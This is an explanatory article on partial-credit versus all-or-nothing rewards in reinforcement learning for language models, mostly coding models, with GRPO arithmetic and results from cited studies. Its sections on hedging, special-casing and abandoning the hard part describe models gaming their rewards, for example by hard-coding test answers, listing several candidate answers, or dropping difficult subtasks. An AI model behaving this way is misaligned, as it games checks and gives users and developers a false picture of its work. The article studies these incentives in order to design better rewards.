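# Partial credit in reinforcement learning: hedging, easy subgoals and the choice between graded and all-or-nothing scoring

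## What partial credit is and what it pays a model to do

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring attempts become more common. Developers use it to improve large language models at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calls it a standard stage in the training of coding agents.

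Many of these tasks have several parts. A program may have to pass a dozen unit tests, each of which checks its output on one input. A question may ask for three facts, or a grader may score an essay against a checklist of criteria, called a rubric. The designer of the training run has to choose how to score an answer that gets only some of the parts right. All-or-nothing scoring, or a binary reward, gives 1 if every part is right and 0 otherwise. Partial credit, or graded scoring, gives a reward that rises with the share of parts satisfied. The choice matters because training strengthens whatever behavior raises the score, and a model can often raise a partial score without getting closer to finishing the task.

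### From a score to a change in the model

Training goes in rounds. The developer takes a prompt, such as a programming problem, and samples many answers to it from the current model. The answers differ because sampling is partly random. Each complete answer is a rollout, and the answers to one prompt form a rollout group. A verifier, a program or model that checks answers, gives each rollout a reward. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the better answers in the group more probable and the worse ones less probable.

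*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known run of this kind. At each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of 512 answers. A verifier scored them by fixed rules, comparing mathematical answers with the known ones and running programs against prepared tests. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team did not use learned judges for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

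The algorithm in that work is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and it grades on a curve. It converts each reward into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

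Suppose four programs are written for the same problem, and the one right program gets a reward of 1 while the three wrong ones get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right program's normalized reward is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one's is −0.58. These figures use the population standard deviation. The course documentation of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, uses the sample version, which gives ±0.94 instead of ±1 for a group of eight with four correct.

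### Three rewards from the same tests

Suppose a problem comes with K tests, and let s_k be 1 if a program passes test k and 0 if it fails. The pass rate r is the sum of the s_k divided by K. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compare three rewards built on these results:

- Binary reward: 1 if r = 1, otherwise 0.
- Pass-rate reward: r itself.
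- Weighted reward: (w_1·s_1 + … + w_K·s_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K), where w_k is the weight the designer attaches to test k.

*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weighted reward equals the pass rate when every test has the same weight. Rubric scores often have the same weighted form, with a judge's verdict on each criterion in place of a test result. Researchers call this additive aggregation, and it lets a good result on one criterion make up for a poor result on another.

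Now give the four programs above a problem with ten tests, and let them pass ten, six, two and two.

| Program | Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.51 |
| B | 6 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | +0.30 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −0.90 |
| D | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −0.90 |

Program B is wrong under both rewards, but training on the pass rate makes it more likely. *CoRPO* (2025) states the general rule that, with a group-average baseline, a failed response gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is above the group's average. This can push a model toward partly correct answers well before it solves any problem.

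Graded rewards for code are older than GRPO. In *CodeRL* (2022), Le, Wang and colleagues trained a model on execution feedback with four reward levels: −1.0 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed a test and +1.0 for one that passed every test. They also scored each program relative to a baseline, which they said lets a model explore imperfect programs as long as they beat the baseline.

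Evaluation mostly keeps to the strict standard. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test of its problem. Evaluators draw n programs, count the c that pass everything, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 16 programs are right, pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820 = 0.45. Plugging the observed rate of 2/16 into 1 − (1 − p)^4 gives only 0.41, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this shortcut is biased. They also declined to report the share of tests passed, which an earlier benchmark had included only to reduce noise when hardly any program was fully correct. Since pass@k counts full-pass solutions and nothing else, a training run can raise its pass-rate reward and leave pass@k where it was; Li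 and colleagues in fact found no reliable gain in final performance.

### Groups without signal

The main argument for partial credit is that a model learns nothing from all-or-nothing scoring when every response in a group fails. If all four programs fail, they all get a reward of 0, even if one was nearly correct and another was nonsense. The average is then 0, so every reward's difference from it is 0, and so is every advantage. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every program passes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with k correct responses out of G, the GRPO update scales with √(k(G−k))/G, which is zero for a unanimous group and largest for an even split.

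How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the task. If each response succeeds with probability q, all G responses get the same score with probability q^G + (1−q)^G. Mehta and colleagues calculate that this happens in 43% of groups of eight when q is 10%, and in 66% when q is 5%. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports even lower success rates for a base model, about 2% of episodes on three sets of simulated robot tasks and 0.4% on a fourth, longer set. At those rates, all eight responses would get the same score in 85% and 97% of groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical training failures, describes a first run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps, and warns that a flat reward looks much like stable training.

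*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that, across training checkpoints of two GRPO variants, the share of problems on which every rollout failed correlated with relative performance at r = −0.86. The correlation is weaker evidence that these failures harm training than it looks, because a worse model fails every rollout on more problems, whatever made it worse.

With partial credit, GRPO can learn from a group in which every program fails. If the four failing programs pass six, two, two and two of their ten tests, their pass-rate rewards are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and their advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. A fully correct program and three failures received the same advantages under the binary reward. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which removes their scale, so it pushes toward the best of a bad group as hard as toward a correct program. A related algorithm, RLOO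 (reinforce leave-one-out), subtracts the average reward of the other responses without dividing by the spread. It would give the six-test program an advantage of 0.4, against 1.0 for a lone full pass among programs scoring zero.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a model that needed such help. The researchers trained a small model on a family of puzzles written in an invented program syntax, where it had no full pass even in 128 attempts per problem. GRPO with a binary reward made no progress. A pass-rate reward helped somewhat, but improvement levelled off after about 100 steps, with full passes still below 0.01%. When the researchers used the pass rate only as a warm-up and then switched to the binary reward, the model spent about 450 steps below 1% and then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%. The warm-up brought the model close enough to full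 solutions for the binary reward to work.

Partial credit is one of several remedies for groups in which every response fails, and it is the one that changes what the model is rewarded for. Such groups give no learning signal because the reward is binary and each response is scored relative to its own group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) removes the comparison with the group. It gives every correct response +1 and every incorrect one −1, so an all-fail group pushes the model away from everything it tried, which on average raises the chance that some later attempt succeeds. The robot researchers kept their binary reward and changed the order of the tasks, starting with those the model sometimes solved and adding others as its skills carried over. *What Broke & Why* recommends a short round of supervised training on examples before reinforcement learning.

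### A task in three parts

Suppose a task has two easy parts and one hard part. A model can attempt all three, which succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise leaves only one part working, perhaps because it ran out of time or broke something. Or it can do only the two easy parts, which always works.

| Strategy | Pass-rate reward, on average | Binary reward, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try for everything | 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 1/3 = 0.53 | 0.30 |
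| Do the two easy parts | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0 |

The two rewards favour opposite strategies. Under the pass rate, trying for everything pays better only once it succeeds more than half the time.

GRPO turns these averages into training updates. Suppose a group has one full attempt and three safe answers. Under the pass rate, a successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and a failed one gets −1.73, so at a 30% success rate the average advantage is −0.69 and training discourages attempts. Under the binary reward, a successful attempt also gets +1.73, but a failed one gets zero because all four answers score the same, so the average is +0.52. Once the model has settled on doing the easy parts and stopping, all four answers score 0.67 under the pass rate and every advantage is zero, as when every answer fails. Training then does nothing to move the model back toward the hard part, and a model that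 stops attempting it at a 30% success rate loses the practice that might have raised that rate above 50%.

Whether the safe strategy is a fault depends on how much the user values partly finished work. Suppose the finished task is worth 1 to the user, the two easy parts together are worth v, and one easy part alone is worth half of v. Doing only the easy parts is then worth v, and trying for everything is worth 0.30 + 0.35v on average, if a failed attempt still leaves one easy part done. The user is better off with the safe strategy when v is above about 0.46, and with the full attempt when v is below that. Scoring by pass rate in effect sets v at 0.67, and all-or-nothing scoring sets it at 0.

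Graded and all-or-nothing scoring each suit some tasks. Someone who needs three letters translated and receives two has about two thirds of what they asked for, so partial credit reflects the value of the work. All-or-nothing scoring would train a model to risk two certain translations for a chance at all three. But if a program that transfers money does the easy parts, checking the balance and debiting the sender, and fails at the hard part, crediting the recipient, it is worthless or harmful, and a reward of 0.67 overstates its value. Exploitation begins where credit differs from value, and the model need not do anything devious, since ordinary training will reinforce work that earns more credit than it is worth.

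A designer can also build the difference into the reward. Mehta and colleagues trained a coding agent with a reward equal to the share of requested checks it satisfied, so 3 of 12 gave 0.25. But they set the whole reward to zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before, even if it satisfied all 12 checks and failed only 1 of 100 tests of existing behaviour. The agent therefore couldn't make up for breaking old features by adding new ones. The trained agent improved on all six outside benchmarks, on one of them from 67.4% to 82.0%. The study had only one training run and no comparison with all-or-nothing scoring, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from partial credit.

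### Hedging, special-casing and abandoning the hard part

A model can earn more credit than its output is worth by hedging, which means giving several candidate answers, or settling for a safe partial result, when it is uncertain. Suppose a question asks for a year and the model is evenly split between two. Guessing one earns 0.5 on average. Naming both earns a full 1 if the verifier checks only whether the right year appears, even though the user has learned little. If a list of two earned half credit, the two options would score the same on average, and a single answer would score higher as soon as the model leaned toward one of the years.

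Special-casing means producing the expected output for particular tests without solving the general problem, for instance by returning 5 whenever the input matches the one in the first test. Le and colleagues worried in 2022 that showing models a benchmark's three tests might occasionally encourage this. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that deliberately leaves room for cheating, found models hard-coding answers to test cases. A pass-rate reward gives credit for each test separately, so a program that hard-codes even one answer gets some credit. Under a binary reward, the program must pass every test, which is harder to do by special-casing but possible when the model can see the tests. Mehta and colleagues hid the tests for the requested behaviour from their agent for this reason.

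Over many updates, the incentive in the three-part task can teach a model to abandon the hard part entirely. This is the hardest of these habits to spot in a training log, because the average reward rises as it develops. When a model goes from always attempting the hard part to never attempting it, its pass rate rises from 0.53 to 0.67, while its pass@1 falls from 30% to zero.

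## Code scored by the share of tests passed

Partial credit is easiest to give in programming, because the unit tests already exist and the verifier only has to count the passes. Li and colleagues tested how this affects the finished model by training the same models with graded and all-or-nothing rewards, changing nothing else.

### The comparison

The experiments used three models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning. Qwen3-4B is smaller still and also reasons at length before it answers, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers without long reasoning. All three trained with GRPO, and the DeepSeek model also trained with RLOO, making four pairs of runs. Each run lasted 768 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, 1,024 in all. The trainer used them for one update, then sampled new ones from the updated model.

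The problems came from LeetCode, a site for practicing programming interview problems, and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems sorted by date. The training set held 3,521 problems, and the test set held 403 later ones. The researchers sampled 16 programs for each test problem, so pass@16 is the share of problems that at least one of the 16 solved. The figures below are percentages over the whole test set.

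| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

At pass@1 the two rewards are within 0.3 points of each other except with Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward is 2.2 points ahead. At pass@16 the binary reward is ahead in all four pairs, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. The models trained on the pass rate therefore got about as many programs right, but failed all 16 attempts on more problems. Partial credit is usually expected to do the opposite, because rewarding near misses should help a model learn to solve problems it can't yet solve.

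None of these gaps is large, and the table has no error bars. For the DeepSeek model with GRPO, the binary version alone solved 15 of the 403 test problems and the pass-rate version alone solved 8. If each of those 23 problems were equally likely to favor either version, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The evidence that binary reward is better at pass@16 therefore depends on the agreement among the four pairs, which are not independent because they share their training and test problems. The evidence that pass-rate reward is no better is stronger, because it produced no meaningful gain in any of the four pairs.

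The DeepSeek model also learned to solve nearly the same problems with either reward. On the training set, both versions solved 2,650 problems and neither solved 774, so they agreed on 97%. Of the other 97 problems, one version solved 52 and the other solved 45. On the test set, they agreed on 94%.

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model improved faster at first when rewarded by pass rate, but the run with binary rewards later caught up. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues think this may be because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which magnifies the small differences between partly correct programs when few programs pass every test. A short GRPO experiment can therefore make the pass rate look better than a full run would.

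### Where the extra signal pointed

The pass rate did add signal beyond a binary reward, which rules out one possible explanation. If the tests for a problem tended to pass or fail together, most programs would score near 0 or 1 and the graded reward would be nearly binary. In the training records, 77.5% of groups with any difference in reward had three or more distinct values, and 47.2% of the programs in those groups scored strictly between 0 and 1.

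The researchers then measured whether this dense signal pushed the model toward correct programs. They took a checkpoint from early in a pass-rate run and picked out problems on which all 16 programs had failed. These are the groups that partial credit is meant to rescue. They then sampled solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and kept the 392 problems for which it produced a program that passed every test. That program served as a reference, and the model never trained on it. For each problem, the probe has three steps:

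1. Compute the log-probability that the model gives to the reference program.
2. Score the 16 failed programs by pass rate, turn the scores into GRPO advantages, and apply one small update to the model.
3. Compute the log-probability of the reference program again and subtract the earlier value.

In symbols, the result is

Δ = log π_θ′(y_full | x) − log π_θ(y_full | x)

where x is the problem, y_full is the reference program, and θ and θ′ are the model's parameters before and after the update. If Δ is positive, the update made a correct program more likely.

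A little calculus shows what Δ depends on. For a small step of size η,

Δ ≈ η · (A_1·g_1 + … + A_16·g_16)

where A_i is the advantage of program i, and g_i measures how far making program i more likely also makes the reference more likely. (It is the inner product of the two gradients.) The advantages in a group add up to zero, so anything that all 16 programs have in common cancels out. What remains is proportional to the covariance between pass rate and g within the group. The update therefore moves toward the correct program only if the programs with higher pass rates are also the ones whose reinforcement helps it.

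For the groups of failed programs, Δ clustered tightly around zero. To check that the probe could detect progress, the researchers added a rewritten copy of the reference program to each group and gave it a reward of 1. Δ then shifted clearly upward under both the pass rate and the binary reward. They rewrote the copy so that the probe would not measure the probability of a text used in the update. The check is easy to pass, since training on a paraphrase of the answer is bound to make the answer more likely, but it does show that the near-zero values were not caused by a fault in the probe.

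The binary reward leaves the model unchanged in these groups, so its Δ is exactly zero. The pass-rate update helped hardly more than no update. It still changed the model, because GRPO's scaling lets an uninformative group move the parameters as much as an informative one.

The probe measures only a single step toward a single correct program, so it might miss progress toward a different correct solution. The early lead in the learning curves suggests that something useful did build up over many steps, perhaps general skills that testing one problem at a time does not detect.

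### A slow program that outranks a nearly correct one

A total near zero could mean that each program contributed almost nothing or that the contributions cancelled. To find out which, Li and colleagues applied the update from one program at a time for 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some updates raised the probability of the reference program and others lowered it, so they largely cancelled.

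One of their problems shows this conflict. Given a grid of whole numbers, a program must return a grid of the same shape in which each cell holds the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12345. The obvious method is to multiply all the cells together once and then divide by each cell in turn. But ordinary division gives wrong answers on remainders, so the program has to keep the full product. For 100,000 cells of nine-digit numbers, that product has about 900,000 digits, and the program must divide it 100,000 times. An efficient method instead multiplies the product of everything before each cell by the product of everything after it, taking the remainder at every step to keep the numbers small.

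In one rollout group, a program that divided the huge product passed 84% of the tests and ran out of time on the rest. Another program was closer to a correct solution but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. This happens because a slow method gives the right answer on every small input and fails only on the large ones, while one mistake in a formula can make nearly every output wrong. The pass rate depends on how many inputs a fault affects, which can be unrelated to how much of the program would have to change to fix it.

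Suppose the nearly correct program passed 20% of the tests and two others passed 40% each. The rewards of 0.84, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 average 0.46, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1.62, −0.26, −0.26 and −1.11. Training then makes the division method more likely and pushes hardest against the program that needed a small fix. Under the binary reward all four get zero, and the model keeps whatever chance it had of writing the fixed version. (Someone who only ever has small grids would be quite happy with the slow program. It is a bad lesson only if the goal is to pass every test.)

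To count how often this happens, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the reference and label the cause of failure. They called a program fixable if it was close to the reference and a small patch could plausibly repair it, and wrong-headed if it used a different core algorithm, relied on heuristics or on patterns in the tests, or was too slow. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 groups, and in 116 of those 318 (36.5%) the best wrong-headed program had a higher pass rate than the best fixable one. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one wrong-headed program had a positive advantage while at least one fixable program had a negative one, so training pushed those programs in the wrong direction.

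The count of 225 is weaker evidence against the pass rate than it looks, because a group is counted if just one program of each kind is misplaced. If every group had eight fixable and eight wrong-headed programs, and the pass rate independently put each program on the right side of the average 80% of the time, about 69% of groups would still meet the condition. The count of 116 is stronger evidence, but in the other 202 groups the best fixable program scored at least as high as the best wrong-headed one. The pass rate is noisy, but it identifies the best program more often than not.

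The smaller count also varies less when the judge or its instructions change. The researchers repeated the labelling with four versions of the instructions and with GPT-5.4 as a second judge. The share of groups in which a program with a wrong approach scored highest stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The share in which training pushed both kinds of program in the wrong direction fell to between 21.5% and 26.6% under GPT-5.4. The original instructions gave the judge each program's pass rate, and without it DeepSeek-R1's own figure dropped from 57% to 42%.

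### Two attempted repairs

If easy tests make the pass rate misleading, one remedy is to give hard tests more weight. *MiMo* (2025), a technical report on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, proposes such a reward. The scheme groups each problem's tests into difficulty levels by how many sampled programs pass them, and bases the reward on those levels. It is modeled on the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for subtasks.

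Li and colleagues built their own version. They collected programs from three models of different strength, measured how often each test was passed, and sorted the tests of each problem into easy, medium and hard. Hard tests then counted for more in the weighted reward. They also tried a two-stage schedule, with the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the remaining 512. These are the results for the DeepSeek model with GRPO:

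| Reward | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 40.6 | 57.6 |
| Pass rate | 40.9 | 55.6 |
| Pass rate weighted by difficulty | 40.4 | 55.3 |
| Pass rate, then binary | 40.6 | 57.8 |

The weighted reward did no better than the plain pass rate, and the grid problem suggests why. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same scheme with weights of 1, 2 and 3 for easy, medium and hard tests. If 33 of 100 tests are easy, 34 medium and 33 hard, the total weight is 200. A slow program that fails the 16 hardest tests loses 48 and scores 0.76 instead of 0.84. A nearly correct program that passes only the 20 easiest scores 0.10 instead of 0.20. The gap between them grows slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66. Weighting by difficulty lowers the score of a program that solves only the easy cases, but it also lowers the score of a nearly correct program whose bug spoils most outputs and leaves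 it passing only easy tests.

The two-stage schedule ended level with the binary reward. A warm-up on the pass rate had been decisive on the puzzles that Sun and colleagues chose because their model could not solve any of them. On the LeetCode and LiveCodeBench problems, the model could learn from the binary reward from the start, so a warm-up had little to add. The schedule did recover the loss at pass@16, which hints that the harm comes from staying on the pass rate late in training, but a single run is weak evidence.

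Xiaomi has not published the key details of its reward, so the weighted version in these runs is an approximation. The researchers also used the same training settings for every reward, which makes the comparison clean, but the pass rate might do better with settings chosen for it.

### What model developers measured, and what they assumed

Mistral, a French AI company, had run a similar comparison a year earlier while developing its first reasoning model. In the standard setup described in *Magistral* (2025), a response to a coding problem earned 0.1 for following the required format and another 0.9 only if its program passed all of 20 randomly chosen tests. Mistral discarded every group of responses that all earned the same reward. In a test run that changed only the reward, it trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with a reward proportional to the share of tests passed. This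 run discarded a third as much data as the standard reward did, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench.

The model's responses also lengthened more slowly than under the binary reward. That matters because, in another of Mistral's experiments, a model's average reward rose roughly with the logarithm of its response length, and longer reasoning was the main way the models improved. A short attempt may often be enough to pass some of the tests, so partial credit gives the model less incentive to reason at length.

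The 2% drop comes from a single ablation. Mistral guesses that partial rewards might send a false signal to incorrect programs and might react to small inconsistencies between implementations. The gradient probe gives some support to the first explanation, but the second is still untested.

Luo, Tan and colleagues, from the Agentica project and the company Together AI, also chose all-or-nothing scoring for DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model released in 2025. The model earned a reward only if its program passed every test. For problems with many tests, the team used the 15 most challenging, according to the technology news site The Decoder. VentureBeat reports that all-or-nothing scoring was meant to keep the model from printing memorized answers to the public tests, or from handling simple edge cases without solving the core problem. The team trained the model on 24,000 problems,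 and its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rose from 53.0% to 60.6%.

This reason is a prediction about what a model would learn under partial credit, not a measurement, and the gain of 7.6 points comes from a whole recipe that never used partial credit. The prediction is plausible because scoring by pass rate gives credit for each hard-coded answer. Li and colleagues came close to testing it. Their judge had a label for programs that overfit the tests, but the published counts combine those programs with slow ones and ones built on the wrong algorithm, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from special-casing.

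Like DeepCoder, Nous Research's 2026 model *NousCoder-14B* was trained with all-or-nothing scoring. It used the same 24,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and −1 for any other. After normalization within the group, these rewards give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The model's accuracy rose from 60.8% to 67.9%, again without a partial-credit run for comparison.

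### Repositories, terminals and faulty tests

Contest problems are short and self-contained, and Li and colleagues left open what would happen when an agent works on real software. Xu and colleagues tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter model to fix reported issues in Python repositories. They stopped any run whose score stayed below the untrained model's for 30 steps in a row. This rule ended the runs rewarded by plain pass rate and by difficulty-weighted pass rate at step 50. Training with the binary reward raised pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues, from 26.0% to 34.6%.

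The pass rate did more damage here than on contest problems, where it had only failed to help. Most of a repository's tests check features that already worked, so an agent that changes nothing gets a high score and can lose much of it by editing the code. A milder variant averaged the pass rates on old and new behavior so that a high rate on one could not make up for a low rate on the other. It ended at 34.5%, level with the binary reward, and only rewards that also corrected for the number of easy tests did clearly better. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that, on ordinary programming problems, the raw pass rate used alone did worse than plain GRPO with a reward for the final outcome, especially on harder benchmarks.

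Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) still use partial credit in *SETA*, where they train agents that work through a computer's command line. The reward is the pass rate plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing every test, so an agent that passes nine of ten tests gets 0.9 and one that passes all ten gets 1.2. They also reject any task in which a test passes before the agent has done anything, so an idle agent earns nothing.

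With this reward, the share of tasks whose rollouts earned usefully different rewards rose from 49% to 86%. This denser signal isn't enough by itself to conclude that the agents learned more than they would have under a binary reward, because the contest runs also had a dense signal and it did not improve the final models.

The best evidence in favor of partial credit for code comes from Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*. They gave it a very low ceiling. A full pass earned 1.1, a program that passed no tests got −0.1, and anything in between earned a tenth of its pass rate. They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 3,300 contest problems of middling difficulty and compared this reward with a binary one on three sets of tests:

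| Tests used in training | LiveCodeBench, binary | LiveCodeBench, capped partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| An existing public set | 65.41 | 66.30 |
| Their own generated tests | 67.84 | 68.39 |
| Their own tests, without the filter for invalid ones | 66.02 | 67.21 |

The gains are small, between 0.5 and 1.2 points, and have no error bars. But they all point the same way, and the largest comes from the noisiest tests. A language model wrote the generated tests, and about 10% of those kept after filtering were invalid. A faulty test can fail a correct program. Under the binary reward, that program gets the same zero as a useless one, whereas with partial credit it can still score higher than others in its group. This problem affected Li and colleagues less, at least on the LeetCode tasks, whose tests had been checked against known solutions.

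The low ceiling also changes which programs get reinforced, but only in groups where at least one program passes every test. Suppose four programs pass 100%, 90%, 50% and 10% of their tests. Under the plain pass rate, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.05, +0.77, −0.35 and −1.47, so training reinforces the 90% program about three-quarters as strongly as the complete one. Under the capped reward, the advantages are +1.73, −0.49, −0.58 and −0.66, close to what a binary reward would give.

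If no program passes every test, the cap makes almost no difference, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels the factor of ten. The one exception is the penalty for passing no tests. When Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the partial credit, results were clearly worse at zero and roughly level from 0.05 to 0.20, which is about what the arithmetic predicts.

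## When easy tests outnumber hard ones

The pass rate counts every test equally, so a program's reward depends on the mix of tests that happens to come with the problem. In programming datasets, that mix leans heavily toward easy tests. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRPO*, measured this on TACO, a collection of about 25,000 contest problems. They took Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, before any further training, and called a test easy if more than 80% of the model's programs passed it. In 53% of the problems, over 90% of the tests were easy. On two other collections, CodeContests and PrimeIntellect, the figures were 58% and 57%. (*VeRPO* is the original version of *Beyond Binary*, whose finding about the raw pass rate came up earlier.)

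Training makes the mix still more uneven. As the model improved, pass rates drifted upward on tests that 20% to 80% of programs had passed at the start, leaving fewer tests that could separate better programs from worse ones.

### What the group average is made of

GRPO reinforces a program for beating its group, so what matters is how easy tests enter the group's average. Let s_ij be program i's result (1 or 0) on test j of K, and w_j the weight of that test. Program i then earns

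r_i = w_1·s_i1 + … + w_K·s_iK

To average this over the group, add up the results test by test instead of program by program:

mean = w_1·ρ_1 + … + w_K·ρ_K

Here ρ_j is the share of the group that passes test j, so the group average is the weighted sum of the per-test pass rates. A test that 95% of programs pass adds nearly its full weight to the average, and a test that 5% pass adds almost none of its weight, so if there are many easy tests, they make up most of the average.

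Easy tests can still contribute more than hard ones even when the hard ones have more weight. Wang and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, if the heaviest test weighs c times as much as the lightest, this happens whenever the easy tests outnumber the hard ones by more than c to 1.

A high average does no harm by itself, though. Subtracting it from a program's reward gives

r_i − mean = w_1·(s_i1 − ρ_1) + … + w_K·(s_iK − ρ_K)

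and a test that every program passes contributes zero to this sum. Passing a test instead of failing it is always worth w_j, whether the test is easy or hard. The trouble is that, as on the grid problem, one slip can fail many tests at once, while there may be only one or two hard tests to gain.

### Eighteen easy tests and two hard ones

Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests and 2 hard ones, and a group has ten programs. Seven of them pass every easy test. The other three each have a bug that makes them fail six easy tests, with no overlap between them, so nine of the ten programs pass each easy test. One of the seven passes one hard test and one of the three passes the other, so each hard test has a pass rate of 0.1.

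With 20 equally weighted tests, fixing a slip that affects six easy ones adds 6/20 = 0.30 to the reward. That is six times the 1/20 = 0.05 added by passing a first hard test.

Wang and colleagues correct the weights in two steps. They first lower the weight of tests that the group already passes:

w_j = exp(−2ρ_j)

This gives 0.165 for each easy test and 0.819 for each hard one. A hard test now weighs about five times as much, but fixing the slip still gains more, 6 × 0.165 = 0.99 against 0.82. They then divide each weight by the density of tests of similar difficulty:

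d_j = exp(−(ρ_j − ρ_1)² / 2σ²) + … + exp(−(ρ_j − ρ_K)² / 2σ²)

with σ set to half the standard deviation of the pass rates. Each test with the same pass rate as test j adds 1 to the density, and a test with a very different pass rate adds almost nothing. In the example σ is 0.12, so the density is 18 for the easy tests and 2 for the hard ones. The final weights are 0.165/18 = 0.009 and 0.819/2 = 0.409. Fixing the slip now gains 0.06, and passing a hard test gains 0.41.

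These are the resulting advantages. As in the paper, they are differences from the group average, without GRPO's division by the spread.

| Programs | Easy tests passed | Hard tests passed | Equal weights | Difficulty weights | Difficulty and density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 18 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.13 | −0.07 |
| Two | 12 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.86 | −0.12 |
| One | 12 | 1 | −0.17 | −0.04 | +0.29 |
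| One | 18 | 1 | +0.13 | +0.95 | +0.34 |

The program that passes a hard test but makes a slip shows the difference between the weightings most clearly. Training discourages it under equal weights, slightly discourages it under difficulty weights, and strongly encourages it when the weights account for density. Encouraging it is correct if the program uses the right method and has made only a small mistake.

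The correction can also reward lucky guesses. Many contest problems ask for −1 when no solution exists, so a program that always prints −1 might pass a hard test. It would earn 0.41 for that test, while a program that passes all 18 easy tests earns 0.165 for them together. The correction also doesn't help when no program in the group passes a test, because that test then adds nothing to any program's reward. On the grid problem described earlier, the slow program would still earn the highest reward unless another program passed the large inputs.

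### A second reward for the whole suite

Wang and colleagues add an all-or-nothing reward for passing every test. They train partly in a setting where the model gets up to four attempts at a problem and sees test results after each one. If the last program passes every test, the reward is 0.95 raised to the number of attempts, so success on the first attempt gives 0.95 and success on the fourth gives 0.81. Otherwise the reward is 0. They subtract the group average from this reward, do the same separately for the partial credit, and add the two results to get the final advantage.

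With one attempt each, if one of ten programs passes every test, the whole-suite reward adds 0.855 to that program's advantage and subtracts 0.095 from each of the others. The 0.855 is more than twice the largest advantage that density-corrected partial credit gives in the example. If no program passes every test, the whole-suite part is zero and partial credit alone determines the direction of the update. Because the advantages are not divided by their spread, a group of failures with similar scores changes the model only a little.

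### Results, and where they come from

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems, with ten sampled responses per problem. Compared with GRPO and a binary reward, their method raised average pass@1 across six benchmarks by 1.26 points when the model had one attempt and by 3.12 points when it had up to four. It also beat a learned reward model by 2.18 points with one attempt. With several attempts, training with the reward model collapsed after about 190 steps.

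The largest gain, 8.83 points, came on problems from the contest site Codeforces when the model had several attempts, where pass@1 rose from 31.61% to 40.44%. Codeforces accounted for nearly half of the total gain in that setting, and the other five benchmarks improved by about 2 points on average. In the paper's training curves, plain GRPO ends at about 34% on Codeforces, which would narrow the gap to 6 points. In a repeat of the experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the largest gain was on LiveCodeBench (6.29 points) and Codeforces improved by only 2.86, so the average gain is steadier than the gain on any single benchmark.

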